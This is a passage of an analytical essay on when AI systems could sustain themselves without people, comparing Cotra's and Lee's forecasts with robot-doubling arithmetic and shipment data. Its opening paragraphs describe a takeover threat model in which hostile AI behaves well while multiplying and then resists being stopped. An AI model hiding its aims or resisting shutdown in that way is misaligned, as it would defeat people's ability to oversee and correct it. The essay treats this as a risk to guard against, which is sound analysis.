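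Karnofsky similarly argues on Cold Takes that people will create huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and may well put them in charge of robots and military equipment. Systems with hostile aims would mostly behave well while their numbers grew. He guesses there will be some warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

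Watching a factory being built can show how much AI systems could do without people, but not whether they would turn against people. An AI that would resist being stopped would order the same machine tools as a trustworthy one, and its factory would look the same.

Governments could limit the capacity for physical self-replication without waiting for evidence of bad intentions. They could ask how long a plant can run without staff, who can cut its power, and where its replacement chips come from. They could also require people to keep running at least one essential step, such as chipmaking, much as Freitas and Merkle suggest keeping a vital resource out of a replicator's reach. The cost of this requirement would be small at first but would rise as human-run chip factories began to slow the rest of production.

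There might be no obvious moment to impose such a rule. Each company would automate its own mine or factory to save money, without any of them deciding to make AI self-sufficient, and the last essential workers could lose their jobs in an ordinary round of layoffs. Cotra points out that chipmaking and AI development are not heavily regulated consumer industries, and that AI companies could buy suppliers that automated too slowly.

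### Competition between states

Binder argues that governments would find it very hard to stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and both would always be tempted to break the agreement.

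Military fears make this worse. An automated economy needs no workers to make weapons and few soldiers to use them, so Binder thinks a small country with one could field more firepower than a much more populous country without one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, even if they lost the race to develop the AI, and how an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. A government that believed this would be very reluctant to pause first.

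Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent ban by one country and weaker against a temporary halt by a few. He says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but the most advanced chips still depend on ASML, so a handful of governments could slow everyone else for some years. Large factories are also easier to count than copies of a program, and a country that broke the agreement would probably need several years for its first doubling. That would give its rivals time to respond, though they might do so by building their own factories.

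A halt that lasted five years and then collapsed could still be worthwhile if people used the time to learn how to check what AI systems would do. Whether states would agree to a halt depends partly on whether they fear losing control of AI more than losing an industrial race to their rivals. A government has no interest in winning that race for AI systems it can't control, but to agree to a halt, it has to believe this could really happen and expect its rivals to believe it too.

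Automation could also weaken the people who want a halt. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. He compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. Citizens could lose this influence even if the AI systems always obeyed the government. Those who wanted limits on automated industry would therefore have the most power to demand them before it was built, when the danger would also be hardest to prove.

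## When machines could sustain themselves

The time governments have to set limits on automated industry depends on when AI systems could do without people. Ajeya Cotra's and Timothy B. Lee's central estimates of that date are at least forty years apart.

### Two forecasts of the same event

Self-sufficient AI could keep multiplying if every human died. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might exist "within five years" and was "more likely than not within ten". She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

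Lee replied, in Cotra and Lee's later discussion, that "20 years is the earliest it sounds plausible to me". His numbers are more detailed than hers:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible; no figure | No figure |
| Within 10 years | More than 50% | No figure |
| Within 20 years | No figure | Less than 10% |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

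Lee's figures imply a more than 40% chance that machines will become able to sustain themselves between 20 and 50 years from now, and a 30–40% chance that this will happen later.

Cotra's forecast depends on her expectation that companies will automate chipmaking, power and mining while they improve AI, rather than afterwards, and that AI will become much more intelligent. She also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

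In a later article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the steps along the way by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all its people vanished. In farming, as in every other major sector, output would fall by 100%, because the combine harvesters would just sit there. She defines three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** machines on their own can produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing the people.
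- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

She thought AI research was already close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, or about five years altogether. AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power plants, would then follow mainly as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough robots.

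AI would be self-sufficient only if its industry could make new chips at least as fast as the old ones failed. An industry that made them more slowly could run without people, but it would shrink.

### Where the gap comes from

Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains only part of the gap between Cotra and Lee. Cotra recalls Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to have too few bodies. Cotra thinks much smarter AI would help with this too, because it could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need and might invent alternatives to ordinary robots. Lee expects such inventions to take much longer.

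The two also disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count. Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a person's and production was going from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 a year. Lee said that progress in manufacturing is very predictable once it starts to scale up. He finds it much harder to predict when robots will be reliable and easy to repair, so he doesn't think the trend has started.

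His 10–20% for "never" comes partly from a comparison with birds. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Similarly, perhaps steel and plastic can't match a human hand. This seems a weak reason for "never", since an industry doesn't need to copy the human hand to get the work done.

Lee's best evidence is that even machines that work well can spread slowly. Six years before the discussion, he went to George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship. The robots were wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects some combination of engineering problems,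 maintenance work and thin profits.

Thin profits would matter less in chipmaking, where customers are already waiting to buy, and might not matter at all to AI systems that prioritized independence over money. But those systems would have as much trouble with maintenance as Starship did.

### A forecast of 0.4%

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published a forecast far more sceptical than Lee's. They put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. By this they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. That is a different milestone from self-sufficient AI, but it also requires a great many robots and chips. They got the number by multiplying a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

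| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% |
| No war, pandemic, regulation or other setback derails it | 38% |
| **All of these** | **0.4%** |

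Most of the forecasters' doubt is about software and the cost of running it. They give those first three steps a combined probability of 3.8%, compared with 28% for robots, chips and power. Someone who now takes the first three steps for granted would get about 10% from the remaining steps. Even that is probably too low by the forecasters' own reasoning, because companies would have more time to build everything else if capable AI arrived well before 2043.

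Multiplying long chains of probabilities like this tends to give answers that are too low. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are, but people rarely adjust enough for those earlier successes.

Suppose a forecast has five steps, and technical progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each step has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, so each looks like a 60% chance on its own. Multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 7.8%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

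(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 ≈ 30%

By the time four steps have succeeded, progress has almost certainly been fast, so the fifth step has an 89% chance and not 60%.

A chain can also count the same problem twice. A war that stopped chip production in 2035 would already make the chip step fail, so it shouldn't lower the total again as a setback. Chains also leave out substitutes. If AI became a hundred times more efficient than the third step requires, the world would need far fewer chips, and the fifth step would become much easier.

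Self-sufficient AI needs every essential input, and one missing component could stop it. But the same general-purpose robots might learn to make most of those inputs, so the probabilities of obtaining them are closely linked. The length of the chain alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss it.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

Since then, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

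| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
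| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some stake in the conclusion. But he judges that his own forecasts were also too slow, and the errors are large.

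This record is a good reason to distrust the low probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for software. It is much weaker evidence about robots and factories, because nearly everything that arrived earlier than forecast happened on computers, and the forecasts about the wider economy were roughly right. On its own, the table is a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it gives little reason to revise estimates of how long it takes to build factories for parts such as gearboxes.

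### Adding up the stages

If AI becomes self-sufficient by way of ordinary robots, the time it takes has three parts: a wait until robots can do the work, the construction of the first factories to mass-produce them, and a series of doublings until there are enough. In years, the total is:

T = W + F + D × log₂(N / N₀)

W is the wait, F is the time to build the first factories, D is the doubling time, N is the number of robots needed, and N₀ is the number at the start.

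Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Lee discusses 100 million to a billion robots, and Cotra discusses "millions of bodies".

| Robots needed | Doublings from 16,000 | Years at one doubling a year | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8.3 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 million | 12.6 | 13 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 15.9 | 16 | 8 |

The 16,000 figure is one year's output, while the targets are numbers of robots in use. If output doubles every year and robots last, the number in use is about twice the latest year's output, so each target is reached about a year earlier. If robots wear out within a year, the targets are reached no earlier.

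By most calculations, a whole automated industry would double roughly once a year. Two doublings a year look possible at first, while robot makers are small and can draw on the rest of the economy. If annual robot output reached the 5–10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, it would have doubled eight or nine times in about five years. Later doublings would also need new mines and power stations. If the first nine doublings came at two a year and the rest at one a year, reaching 100 million would take about eight years.

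The next table combines the parts. Neither Cotra nor Lee divides a forecast this way, so the last two rows are rough reconstructions.

| Case | Wait for capable robots (years) | First factories (years) | Doublings (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable robots soon, 100 million needed, one doubling a year | 2 | 1 | 12.6 | About 16 |
| Capable robots soon, 100 million needed, two doublings a year | 2 | 1 | 6.3 | About 9 |
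| Cotra: AI research first, then 5 million robots at two doublings a year | 5 | 1 | 4.1 | About 10 |
| Lee: 100 million to 1 billion robots | 30–40 | Included in the doublings | 10–20 | 50 |

Most of Lee's fifty-year forecast is the wait for a robot with a good enough body. He expects it to take 10–20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. That is not especially pessimistic, since doubling steadily once a year would take 13–16 years. If he became convinced that a good enough robot already existed, his reasoning would bring his forecast down to 10–20 years.

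The wait is also the longest part of Cotra's timeline, but only slightly. Her row also shows why her estimate depends on companies automating in parallel, because four years of doublings is hard to reconcile with a delay of only a couple of years after the capabilities exist. If robot output doubled every year during the five-year wait, five of the 8.3 doublings would be finished by the end of it. The rest would take less than two years at the faster rate, for a total of about seven years.

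If capable robots arrive within two years, most of the time before machines could sustain themselves is spent on the doublings that follow, even at two doublings a year. The doubling time then matters more than any further progress in AI.

Faster AI research would shorten the wait more than the stages that follow it. A ten-year wait, a year for the first factories and 12.6 years of doublings add up to about 24 years. If AI research cut the wait fivefold, to two years, the total would fall to about 16 years. Eliminating the wait would still leave nearly 14. Better AI could also speed up construction, improve factory designs and reduce the number of robots needed, but builders would still have to pour concrete and smelt metal.

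The weakest assumption in this calculation is probably that the first factories take one year to build. A year is reasonable for a robot plant in China, but too short for a robot plant in most Western countries or a cutting-edge chip factory anywhere. Chip factories matter because AI would not be self-sufficient, even with a hundred million robots, if those robots could not make its chips.

### Signs that would change their minds

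Cotra and Lee ended their discussion with what they would watch for over the next two to three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She also wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would help show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robot control stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also conclude that things were moving more slowly if machines of some kind didn't take over more of the work of making chips and power.

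Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would count a rapid rise in their numbers as evidence against his own view, even if the robots were mediocre. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Humanoid robot shipments are rising quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole of 2025. Counterpoint's total for the first three quarters is more than 38,000, which leaves about 22,000 for the first half. Another firm, IDC, has similar figures. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China shipped more than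 19,000 in that half, which implies about 24,000 worldwide.

At the third quarter's pace, companies would ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. That is two doublings above the 2025 figure, and reaching 100 million would take another 10.6 doublings. Omdia, a third research firm, expects growth to slow to an average of about one doubling a year, with shipments rising from 15,000 in 2025 to more than 1.12 million in 2031, according to 凤凰网's *Omdia：人形机器人2031年出货量超112万台* (2026).

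Most of these robots do not do the work that self-sufficient AI would need. DIGITIMES says shops, theme parks and public venues account for most of the recent growth. Omdia expects about 70% of 2026 humanoids to go into jobs where mistakes matter less, such as customer service, catering and logistics, and about 30% into more demanding industrial work, such as car assembly. It still considers hands with a sense of touch the main obstacle to wider use.

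The rise in shipments should move Lee some way towards Cotra's view by his own test, but not all the way, because a robot that greets shoppers can be a commercial success without being able to replace a worn bearing. Lee also asked about cost and ease of repair, which shipment counts don't measure. More useful figures would be the share of factory humanoids that still work after a year of full shifts and the hours of human labour needed to keep them running.
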